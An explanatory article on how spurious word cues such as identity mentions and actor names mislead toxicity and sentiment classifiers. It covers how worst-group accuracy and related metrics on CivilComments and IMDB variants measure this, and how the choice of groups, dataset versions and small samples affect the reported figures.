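# Spurious word cues in toxicity and sentiment classifiers, and what worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and IMDB shows about debiasing

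## How word cues mislead text classifiers, and why average accuracy hides it

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A toxicity classifier labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic, usually so that a website can hide the toxic ones or send them to a human moderator. A sentiment classifier labels reviews, such as film reviews, as positive or negative. Both learn from examples that people have labelled, and both pick up words that often appear with a label but don't determine it. Comments that mention gay people or Muslims are toxic more often than comments in general, and reviews that name the director Steven Spielberg tend to be positive, so a classifier can do better than chance from these words alone. It then mislabels harmless comments about Muslims and negative reviews of Spielberg films.

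These errors barely affect average accuracy, the share of all test examples that a classifier gets right. Researchers who work on debiasing, which means trying to stop classifiers from relying on misleading word cues, therefore also measure accuracy separately for particular combinations of word and label. They do this on datasets including CivilComments, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity, and IMDB, which contains film reviews.

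Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxic text as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation, and they concede that this is a subjective judgement. Their paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, is the source of the CivilComments data. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google sister company that provides a free scoring service called Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

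### From a pretrained model to a classifier

Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Pretraining, the first of its two training stages, uses 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, all without toxicity, sentiment or other labels. In this stage, 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) are chosen at random and most of those are blanked out, and the model is trained to predict the chosen tokens from the words on either side. It is also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source.

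The second stage, fine-tuning, turns this general model into a classifier. Engineers add one output layer and train on labelled examples. For a two-label task, the new layer of the smaller BERT model has 1,536 weights, and fine-tuning adjusts these along with the 110 million existing parameters. Devlin and colleagues estimate that reproducing any of their results takes an hour or less on a single specialised processor. The classifier retains a good deal of English from pretraining, but it has to learn from the labelled examples what separates a toxic comment from a harmless one.

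Fine-tuning needs a target, and the usual one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training: choose the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all training examples. In the notation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, slightly simplified,

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

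where $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $n$ the number of training examples and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty that typically grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction. If some word makes the label easier to guess, putting weight on that word lowers the average, and training will put weight on it.

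In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained toxicity models on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using convolutional networks, an older design than BERT. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of comments overall. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same rate held in training, a comment with the word was toxic with a probability of about 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%, six times the base rate. A model with no other evidence minimizes its loss by predicting that probability, and "I am a gay man" contains very little other evidence.

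A network that uses context could in principle learn which uses of the word are harmless. But by the same rounded figures, the whole training set held only about 270 harmless comments with the word, roughly 0.2% of the data. Dixon and colleagues also conclude that so few examples give the network no error signal to force it to learn the distinction. Not every identity term had this problem. "Atheist" and "feminist" were no more frequent in toxic comments than elsewhere, while "queer" was five times as frequent.

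### Words that go with a label and words that express it

A *cue* is a word, phrase or other surface feature that a classifier can use to guess the label. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data even though the cue does not determine the label. In toxicity classification, the most concerning cue is the *identity mention*, a reference in a comment to a demographic group, such as Black people, Muslims or women.

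Film reviews are the other standard example. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) looked at a simple sentiment classifier that adds up a weight for each word. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight. "Seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure". "Boring" also had a strong negative weight, but that weight is justified because a reviewer who calls a film boring is giving the verdict the classifier is meant to detect. Their criterion is whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. "Spielberg" doesn't meet it, because replacing the name with another director's would leave the review just as favourable.

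A word's large effect on a classifier does not show that the word is a spurious cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to rewrite comments without a given kind of word while keeping their meaning, then measured how much a fine-tuned BERT's predictions changed. Removing religious, racial or sexual-orientation terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. The edits often removed several kinds of word at once, so each figure is an upper bound for the kind it names. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are hard to call spurious because insult is a large part of what toxicity means. On IMDB, removing words like "terrible" and "superb" in the same way changed predictions by less than one point on average, which is desirable because a hostile review is still hostile after "terrible"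 is paraphrased away.

Wang and Culotta give the simplest explanation for the link between identity and toxicity, which is that some groups are often harassed, so their names appear in abuse. Borkan and colleagues add the mix of online users, labellers' biases, and how comments were selected for labelling. If labellers' biases cause the link, some of the labels are wrong, and no score computed against those labels will reveal the errors.

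### Why an ordinary test set rewards the cue

Developers normally test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the same collection they train it on. Any cue that correlates with the label in training therefore also correlates with it in testing, so a model that uses the cue can score higher than one that ignores it.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, demonstrated this by planting a cue in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. They deleted the word "honestly" throughout, then put it back at a rate set by the star rating, in none of the one-star reviews, half of the three-star reviews and all of the five-star reviews. A BERT model fine-tuned on these reviews predicted the rating with 63.4% accuracy on a test set with the same rates, but only 36.4% when the rates were reversed. In a second task, with four emotions as labels, accuracy fell from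 91.4% to 20.3%, worse than guessing at random. Few natural cues are this strong, so the size of these drops is little guide to real data, but testing only on data with the same cue pattern as the training set would not have revealed them.

Bias from natural cues is even easier to overlook because the affected examples are rare. If the Wikipedia model had misjudged every harmless comment containing "gay", its average accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Dixon and colleagues encountered this problem when they reduced their model's bias by adding 4,620 harmless passages with the affected terms to its training data. On artificial sentences such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", the variation in false alarms between terms fell by more than a quarter. On the ordinary test set, the AUC, a common overall measure that gives the probability that a random toxic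 comment scores higher than a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959, so anyone choosing between the two models by AUC would have kept the more biased one.

### Who bears the errors

A word cue can lead a toxicity classifier to label harmless comments toxic, and a website may then hide them. This harms the commenters, who are often writing about themselves. The classifier can also miss abuse that lacks the cue, which harms the people the abuse targets.

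In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found both false alarms and missed hate. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among those that contributed most to false alarms. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. Those statements came from a dataset that consists largely of machine-written hate without slurs. On that dataset, Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. The two failures are related, because a system that relies on the names of groups has little else to detect hate with when a writer avoids those names.

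The effect of an error on people also depends on how a website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest toxicity scores, harmless comments containing the word "gay" would appear sooner than others, and everyone else would be disadvantaged by waiting longer.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors of language models now used for moderation. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared moderators on seven safety benchmarks with equal shares of harmful and harmless items. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 84.7%, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless personal disclosure. Hu separates the errors only by label, so measuring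 how much of the over-flagging is due to identity mentions would require splitting them by cue as well.

### Scoring each group separately

A *group* consists of the examples that share a label and a cue value, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. Sagawa and colleagues, whose training method group DRO relies on this division, form one group for every combination of the two. Two labels and a cue that is either present or absent make four groups. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples, and with $\hat{y}_i$ as the predicted label, group accuracy is

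$$\text{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

that is, the share of the group's examples that the classifier gets right. If every example belongs to exactly one group, and the set $G$ of all groups covers $n$ examples in total, the three summary scores are

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in G} \text{acc}_g$$

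$$\text{average group accuracy} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{acc}_g$$

Average accuracy weights each group by its size. Average group accuracy counts all groups equally, and worst-group accuracy ignores every group except the lowest.

The following figures are invented. A toxicity classifier faces 10,000 test comments:

| Group | Comments | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity mention | 7,500 | 98% | 150 |
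| Toxic, no identity mention | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| Non-toxic, identity mention | 1,500 | 60% | 600 |
| Toxic, identity mention | 500 | 90% | 50 |

The classifier gets 9,050 comments right, so its average accuracy is 90.5%, but its average group accuracy is 79.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. It wrongly flags 40% of harmless comments that mention an identity and 2% of those that don't. Nearly two thirds of all its errors are on 15% of the comments.

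In this example, a quarter of the comments with an identity mention are toxic, compared with one in sixteen of the rest, so a mention points towards "toxic". Researchers call the groups where the cue points to the right label *majority groups* (here the first and last rows) and the groups where it points to the wrong label *minority groups* (the two middle rows). These names don't always match the groups' sizes, since the 1,500 harmless comments with a mention form a minority group but outnumber the 500 toxic comments with a mention, which form a majority group.

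A program that called every comment non-toxic would have an average accuracy of 90% on this test set, half a point below the classifier, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Suppose instead that retraining the classifier raises accuracy on the third group from 60% to 80% and lowers it on the first from 98% to 94%. The third group then has 300 fewer errors and the first has 300 more, so average accuracy stays at 90.5%. Worst-group accuracy rises to 70%, because the toxic comments without a mention are now the worst group, and further gains in the third group would not raise it. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than the average. For 500 comments at 70% accuracy, the standard error is about two points, compared with 0.3 for the average over all 10,000.

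Measured gaps can be as wide as the one in the invented example. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with standard training, and it had an average accuracy of 92.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.0%. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, had a lower worst-group accuracy of 55.7%.

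## How groups are defined and scored on CivilComments

CivilComments contains 1,804,875 comments that readers posted under online articles through a platform of the same name. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and 8% of the comments count as toxic. For about 450,000 comments, crowd workers also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities from a list the comment refers to. People recognise references that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". The cue in this dataset is therefore a subject that many different words can express.

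These 450,000 comments are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of them so that the workers would see identity mentions often. Debiasing work usually starts from the version of these comments in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data whose make-up differs from the training data. At least ten workers rated each comment, and the majority decided whether it counts as toxic. The WILDS version has 269,038 training comments, 45,180 validation comments for choosing between models, and 133,782 test comments. All comments under one article are in the same part, so no test comment comes from a discussion used in training.

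Koh and colleagues score eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. To get groups large enough to measure, they merged five of the original categories into LGBTQ and another five (Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other) into "other religions". Merging can hide errors. For example, Borkan and colleagues found that comments about Jewish people were among those whose scores skewed most towards toxicity, but WILDS averages the results for these comments with those for comments about atheists and Buddhists. The groups are also based on who a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the benchmark does not test whether a classifier misclassifies comments written in a particular group's dialect.

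### Sixteen overlapping groups and one score

Each identity gives two groups, the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic comments that mention it, which makes 16 in all. For an identity $a$, the hit rate or true positive rate, $\text{TPR}_a$, is the share of toxic comments mentioning $a$ that the classifier flags. The correct-rejection rate or true negative rate, $\text{TNR}_a$, is the share of non-toxic comments mentioning $a$ that it leaves alone. Each rate is simply the accuracy on one of the 16 groups, so the lowest group accuracy is

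$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{a}\,\min\left(\text{TPR}_a,\ \text{TNR}_a\right).$$

The test groups differ a good deal in size and in how often they are toxic. The counts are from Koh and colleagues, and the shares follow from them:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
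| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |

The groups overlap. For example, one harmless comment in the data asking what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing counts in two groups. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group and affect only the average accuracy.

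Splitting each identity by label prevents a classifier from scoring well while missing toxic comments. With eight undivided groups, a program that called every comment non-toxic would have a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, its accuracy on comments that mention Black people. With 16 groups, its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every toxic comment. Koh and colleagues also argue for the split because two identities can have the same overall accuracy even when the errors on one are mostly false alarms and the errors on the other are mostly missed abuse. They concede that worst-group accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, although a website's operators may consider one worse.

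### What standard training scores

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with standard training. Over five runs with different random seeds, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Toxic comments that mention other religions were among the weak groups, at 57.4%. The worst-group figure can be lower than any single group's five-run average because it averages the lowest group accuracy from each run, and the worst group can differ between runs.

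Accuracy was lower on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones, and the model missed about 43% of the toxic comments about other religions. These are the opposite of the error in the "I am a gay man" example, which was a false alarm. Because identity mentions correlate with toxicity, toxic comments that mention a religion are a majority group, where the cue helps. The standard baseline figure on CivilComments therefore largely reflects how much abuse the model misses. Toxic comments are scarce in training, so predicting "non-toxic" in uncertain cases gives the best average accuracy. Koh and colleagues raised the worst-group figure to 69.2% just by sampling the two labels equally.

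### How much evidence an identity mention gives

A coarser version of the dataset asks only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Combined with the label, this makes four groups that do not overlap and together cover every comment. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the training counts:

| | Identity mention | No identity mention |
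|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |

Of the 108,121 comments that mention an identity, 17,784 (16.4%) are toxic, compared with 12,731 (7.9%) of the 160,917 that don't. Comments with a mention are about twice as likely to be toxic, but most are still non-toxic, so a classifier that used only this cue would always predict "non-toxic". The same is true for each identity separately. Even among comments that mention Black people, fewer than a third are toxic. Other benchmarks have much stronger cues. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, 76% of the training pairs with a word such as "never" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest, so a classifier that used only that cue would predict "contradiction" whenever such a word appeared.

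On CivilComments the cue can only tip a decision that the rest of the comment leaves open. Suppose, as a simplification, that the other wording $w$ of a comment is independent of the mention $a$ once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid w,a)}{P(\text{non-toxic}\mid w,a)}=\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})}{P(w\mid\text{non-toxic})}\times\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid a)}{P(\text{non-toxic}\mid a)}.$$

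Without a mention, the last factor is 12,731/148,186, so "toxic" is the more likely label only if the wording is at least 11.6 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. With a mention, 5.1 times is enough. Wording that is eight times as common in toxic comments would give a 41% chance of toxicity without a mention and 61% with one. The mention would therefore change the classifier's answer only for wording with a ratio between 5.1 and 11.6.

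The required ratio varies by identity. By the test counts, it is 2.2 for comments that mention Black people and 9.6 for those that mention Christians. One model that Koh and colleagues trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments fits this pattern. Its accuracy on harmless comments was lowest for mentions of Black people (72.2%), followed by White (73.4%), LGBTQ (76.0%) and Muslim (80.7%), and highest for Christian (92.6%). The four lowest-scoring identities also have the largest toxic shares, in the same order. A model that used the mention as evidence would produce this ordering, but so would a dataset in which harmless comments on those subjects are harder to judge.

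### The same model under different versions

The same model scores differently on different versions of the dataset. The model just described has an average accuracy of 90.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on the 16 groups, where its weakest group is toxic comments that mention Christians. The four-group version pools these with all other toxic comments that mention an identity. Weighting the published accuracies by group size gives a pooled accuracy of about 75%, an approximation because comments with several identities count more than once. The model's worst-group accuracy on the four groups is therefore at most about 75%. It could be lower because the four-group version also includes toxic comments that mention no identity, which the 16 groups leave out.

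A third version has about 148,000 training examples. Its size suggests that it lists a comment once for every identity the comment mentions and omits comments that mention none. Listed this way, the test set has 71,854 entries, so the WILDS training set, which is twice as large and has similar proportions, would have about 145,000. If this is right, the 16 groups have the same members, and a given model's worst-group score doesn't change. Average accuracy for the same model would fall from 90.2% to about 84%, because the easier comments are gone.

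Training on such a list also produces a different model, because 17.9% of the entries are toxic, compared with 11.3% of the WILDS training comments. Standard training should therefore bias the model less towards predicting "non-toxic". *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints a standard-training result of 85.4% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy from an earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues. The low average suggests that the result comes from this third version.

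Published worst-group accuracies for standard training therefore vary by nearly eight points. Koh and colleagues report 56.0%. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which proposes a training method that needs no group labels, reports 57.2% for BERT on the 16 groups. Idrissi and colleagues report 61.3%, also for BERT, after trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Park and colleagues cite 63.7%. These figures come from separate training runs with different tuning, so the choice of version explains only some of the spread. Depending on the baseline, a new method that reaches 65% improves on standard training by nine points or by about one. A fair comparison requires a baseline from the same version and the same tuning procedure.

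### Measures that need no threshold

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and every accuracy so far depends on the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Websites choose different thresholds, and some only sort comments by score, so Borkan and colleagues proposed five measures that use the scores directly. Each compares comments that mention an identity (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background). Three of them compute the AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, on chosen parts of the data.

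| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor separation within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | False alarms on harmless mentions |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Missed abuse that mentions the identity |

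The other two are average equality gaps, which compare comments that have the same label. If $s_i$ is the score of a random toxic comment from the background and $s_j$ that of a random toxic comment from the subgroup, then

$$\text{positive average equality gap} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(s_i > s_j).$$

The negative gap is the same quantity for non-toxic comments. A gap is 0 if neither the subgroup nor the background tends to score higher, 0.5 if the subgroup always does, and −0.5 if the background always does.

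An invented example shows how these measures differ from a minimum accuracy. Two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.5 and 0.7. In the subgroup, two harmless comments score 0.4 and 0.6, and two toxic ones score 0.8 and 0.9. The subgroup AUC is 1, because every toxic subgroup comment scores higher than every harmless one. The BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the harmless subgroup comment at 0.6 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.5. Both gaps are 0.5, so the classifier scores all comments that mention the identity too high.

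With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one of the two harmless mentions, and worst-group accuracy is 50%. This figure alone doesn't show whether the scores are shifted or the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless mentions. A separate threshold for the subgroup would fix a shift, but only a better model would fix poor separation. With a threshold of 0.65, the classifier labels every subgroup comment correctly. A WILDS-style score would then be 100%, even though the classifier now misses the toxic comment scored 0.5, because that comment mentions no identity and so belongs to no group.

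Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to see which measures change. When all of the subgroup's scores rose slightly, but no harmless comment scored above a toxic one, the three AUCs stayed at 0.99 or higher while both gaps reached 0.42. Accuracy in that case would be perfect only with a well-chosen threshold. When the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments less well within the subgroup, the subgroup AUC fell to 0.93 and the other two AUCs stayed at 0.99. None of the five measures changed when the subgroup's toxic and harmless scores were more spread out but had the same means and still did not overlap.

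They also compared an early version of Perspective API's toxicity model with a later one, whose developers had added harmless training text to reduce bias. On artificial sentences with the word "homosexual", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91. An AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The negative gap only fell from 0.50 to 0.45, so the later version still scored harmless sentences with the word higher than nearly all other harmless sentences, but usually lower than toxic ones. For "bisexual", this gap grew from 0.35 to 0.41, although the BPSN AUC improved from 0.97 to 0.99. On real comments, most of the improvement was in those under 100 characters, where the developers had added most of the text.

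A public competition on the CivilComments data ranked entries by a weighted combination of AUC measures. Koh and colleagues replaced this metric with worst-group accuracy, mainly for simplicity and after consulting the dataset's creators. They add that subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes each subgroup can have its own threshold. The objection is fair for subgroup AUC, which is a perfect 1 in the invented example even though no shared threshold classifies all eight comments correctly. It applies less to BPSN and BNSP, which compare the scores of comments inside the subgroup with those outside it and so detect when the groups need different thresholds.

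### Pairs of identities

Each of the 16 groups is defined by a single identity and a label, so a classifier could do well on comments about women and on comments about Black people but badly on comments about Black women. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests for this by adding groups for pairs of identities. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and two labels per pair give 56 more groups, for a total of 72.

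Worst-group accuracy was lower on the 72 groups than on the 16 for every method. Standard training fell from 57.2% to 52.8%, and group DRO, which uses group labels in training, fell from 70.0% to 63.0%. Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, dropped the most, from 69.4% to 60.5%. JTT was second only to group DRO on 16 groups, but on 72 it also fell behind both variants of the paper's own method and plain label balancing, which went from 67.7% to 61.9%. A method's lead of a point or two on the 16 groups is therefore weak evidence that it handles combinations better.

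A drop was expected because the 72 groups include the original 16, so the lowest accuracy among them can't be higher than before. The drops of four to nine points could mean that the models really are worse on particular combinations of identities, but Koh and colleagues had warned that the dataset is too small to estimate accuracy on such combinations well. Only 520 toxic test comments mention other religions, and only some of those also mention a given second identity, such as Muslims or women.

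### Why the lowest score is noisy

Even without pairs, 520 comments out of 133,782 can determine a model's worst-group accuracy. At 57.4% accuracy, the standard error for a group this size is 2.2 percentage points, and classifying five more or five fewer comments correctly changes the accuracy by about one point. Koh and colleagues tried to limit the problem by tripling the size of the original test set and merging identities. They also left out psychiatric and mental illness as an identity because it had too few examples.

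Random variation between training runs adds to this error. Across Koh and colleagues' five standard-training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for worst-group accuracy, so the standard error of the mean worst-group accuracy is 1.6 points. If two methods both vary this much, a gap of up to about 4.5 points between their five-run means could easily be due to chance. More runs would reduce this error but not the error from the small groups, because every run is tested on the same 520 comments.

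Taking the minimum also biases the result downwards, because it tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% on each of 16 groups, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of two points. The lowest of the 16 would be about 66.5% on average. With 72 such groups it would be about 65%, even though the true accuracy on each is still 70%. Overlap between real groups reduces this bias, but the small size of the pair groups increases it.

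The validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, is a third the size of the test set. Its smallest group has only about 175 comments, so accuracy on that group has a standard error of nearly four points. In Koh and colleagues' runs, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 50.5% on validation data and 56.0% on test data, while its average accuracy differed by 0.1 points.

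## How groups are made on IMDB, which has none of its own

CivilComments has groups because crowd workers marked which identities each comment mentions. IMDB's film reviews have sentiment labels but no annotations for the actors, directors or genres they mention, so researchers who want to measure worst-group accuracy have to choose a cue and form the groups themselves. Some look for words that already tend to appear with praise or criticism, and others insert a cue at a rate they control. A third approach uses no groups and has people rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment. "Worst-group accuracy on IMDB" can therefore refer to several quite different tests.

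### Several datasets called IMDB

In most papers, "IMDB" refers to the dataset that Maas and colleagues published in 2011. It has 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, split equally between training and testing. The labels are based on the reviewers' scores out of ten. According to *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023), reviews with a score of 4 or less are negative, those with 7 or more are positive, and no film has more than 30 reviews.

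IMDB leaves out reviews with a score of 5 or 6, where a misleading name would most easily change a classifier's prediction. The limit on reviews per film weakens the link between a single film's cast and a label, although an actor with many films can still appear in hundreds of reviews. The labels come from the writers' own ratings, so they don't depend on how a crowd worker felt about the subject.

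Wang and Culotta use "IMDB" to mean a different dataset, Pang and Lee's 2005 collection of 10,662 single sentences from film reviews. A single sentence usually contains much less evidence of the writer's opinion than a full review, so one name in it can influence the prediction more. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a third dataset, "IMDB Genres", which it credits to Maas and colleagues. This dataset contains 87,533 plot descriptions labelled by genre, as thriller or romance, rather than by sentiment.

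### Words that people judge spurious

Wang and Culotta look for cues already in the text. They fit a classifier with one weight per word and keep the 366 words with the largest positive or negative weights. They then estimate how much each word contributes to the label by comparing sentences with similar surrounding words.

Take a sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$. They remove $w$, keep up to five words on either side, and use BERT to turn this context into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar contexts. Then they search for the closest context around some other word, in a sentence $s^*$ that doesn't contain $w$. With labels $y$ of +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the average treatment effect of $w$ over the $N$ sentences that contain it is

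$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\ni\,w}\left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right).$$

For example, the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches the negative "it's rare to see a movie that", which adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matches one with "under the direction of kevin", and both are positive, so this pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg". A word probably expresses sentiment if many of its pairs have opposite labels, and is probably spurious if most have the same label.

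The estimate depends on the quality of the matches. Suppose the best matches for sentences with a rare name are no more similar to them than random sentences. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the matched labels then average about 0, and $\tau_w$ is just the average label of the sentences with the name. This is the raw correlation that the matching was supposed to correct. A director whose name appears only in positive sentences would get a $\tau_w$ of about 1, even though the name doesn't affect the sentiment.

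Wang and Culotta therefore combine $\tau_w$ with other measurements, mostly of how close the matches are. They had annotators label 90 of the words as spurious and 174 as genuine, then trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the measurements. It separated the two kinds of word on IMDB with an AUC of 0.776, or 0.741 when trained on words from Kindle book reviews instead. This suggests that annotators would not have to label words again for every dataset.

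The spurious words then define a minority group, such as negative sentences with "spielberg" or positive ones with "seagal", and a majority group with the opposite pairings. Wang and Culotta deleted words from the classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and measured AUC on both groups. AUC rose by up to 20% on the minority group and fell by about 20% on the majority group. The combined AUC fell gradually because the majority group is larger. On two toxicity datasets, they measured accuracy instead, and deleting words raised minority-group accuracy by up to 20% for Wikipedia comments and up to 30% for tweets.

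Of the IMDB constructions described here, only this one tests natural cues in unedited text, but it has weaknesses as a benchmark. The candidate words come from a classifier with one weight per word, so a phrase or a topic can't become a cue, and a different classifier would give different groups. Each group also pools many words, so its overall accuracy can hide a severe failure on one name. CivilComments avoids this by taking the minimum accuracy over separate identities. BERT also relied little on the words that Ravuru and Srivastava removed from IMDB reviews, which suggests that a cue that matters to a simple classifier may not matter to a stronger one.

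### Actor names inserted at a chosen rate

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, insert the cue themselves, so they know exactly how strongly it correlates with the label. Their dataset, ActorCorr, is built from the IMDB reviews collected by Maas and colleagues. A program finds the names of people in each review and replaces them with placeholders, which can then be filled with the name of any actor of the same gender. They shorten each review to two sentences, chosen around a name if the review has one.

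They then choose two actors, more or less arbitrarily, and insert one's name into a few positive training reviews and the other's into a few negative ones. One pair is Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, and another is Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart. Each of the roughly 10,000 test reviews appears in three versions: with its original name, with the name tied to positive reviews, and with the name tied to negative ones. The classifier is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fine-tuned to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

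When 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72, contained an inserted name, the average accuracies over four pairs of actors were:

| | Original name | Name tied to positive reviews | Name tied to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The worst group is negative reviews containing the name tied to positive reviews, at 33.4% accuracy. Eshuijs and colleagues instead summarise the effect with the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), the average drop in accuracy when the misleading name replaces the original one. Here, the ACAC is ((84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)) / 2 = 33.1 points.

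Because the three versions of a review differ only in the name, a drop in accuracy can't be due to one group having harder reviews. Comparisons between groups on CivilComments don't have this advantage.

The size of the drop, however, depends largely on which names the researchers inserted, how often they inserted them, and how consistently each name matched a label. A worst-group accuracy from ActorCorr means little without these details. With names in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name, and worst-group accuracy was between 1% and 7%, depending on the pair of actors. At 0.1%, the effect also depended on the pair. Tom Hanks's name left accuracy on negative reviews almost unchanged (79.3%, down from 79.4%), while Morgan Freeman's lowered it from 69.6% to 53.7%. Even when only 80% of the reviews with a name had the matching label, at the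 same 0.1% rate, accuracy with the misleading name fell by 4 points.

### How the name reaches the prediction

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect of the names inside GPT-2. Each of the model's layers has attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each word separately. To find which parts produced the effect, they ran the model on a review with an inserted name and again with a random name of the same length and gender. They then copied one part's output at a time from one run to the other and measured how far the model's preference between the two labels shifted.

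A few attention heads in the late layers have most of the direct effect, especially head 2 in layer 11. These heads put more weight on the inserted names than on random ones and push the prediction towards the label that goes with the name. The information they copy comes mainly from the MLPs, especially the first layer's, which appear to retrieve what the model has learned about the name. At the position of the name, the model has processed only the text up to that point, so the push towards a label doesn't depend on the rest of the review.

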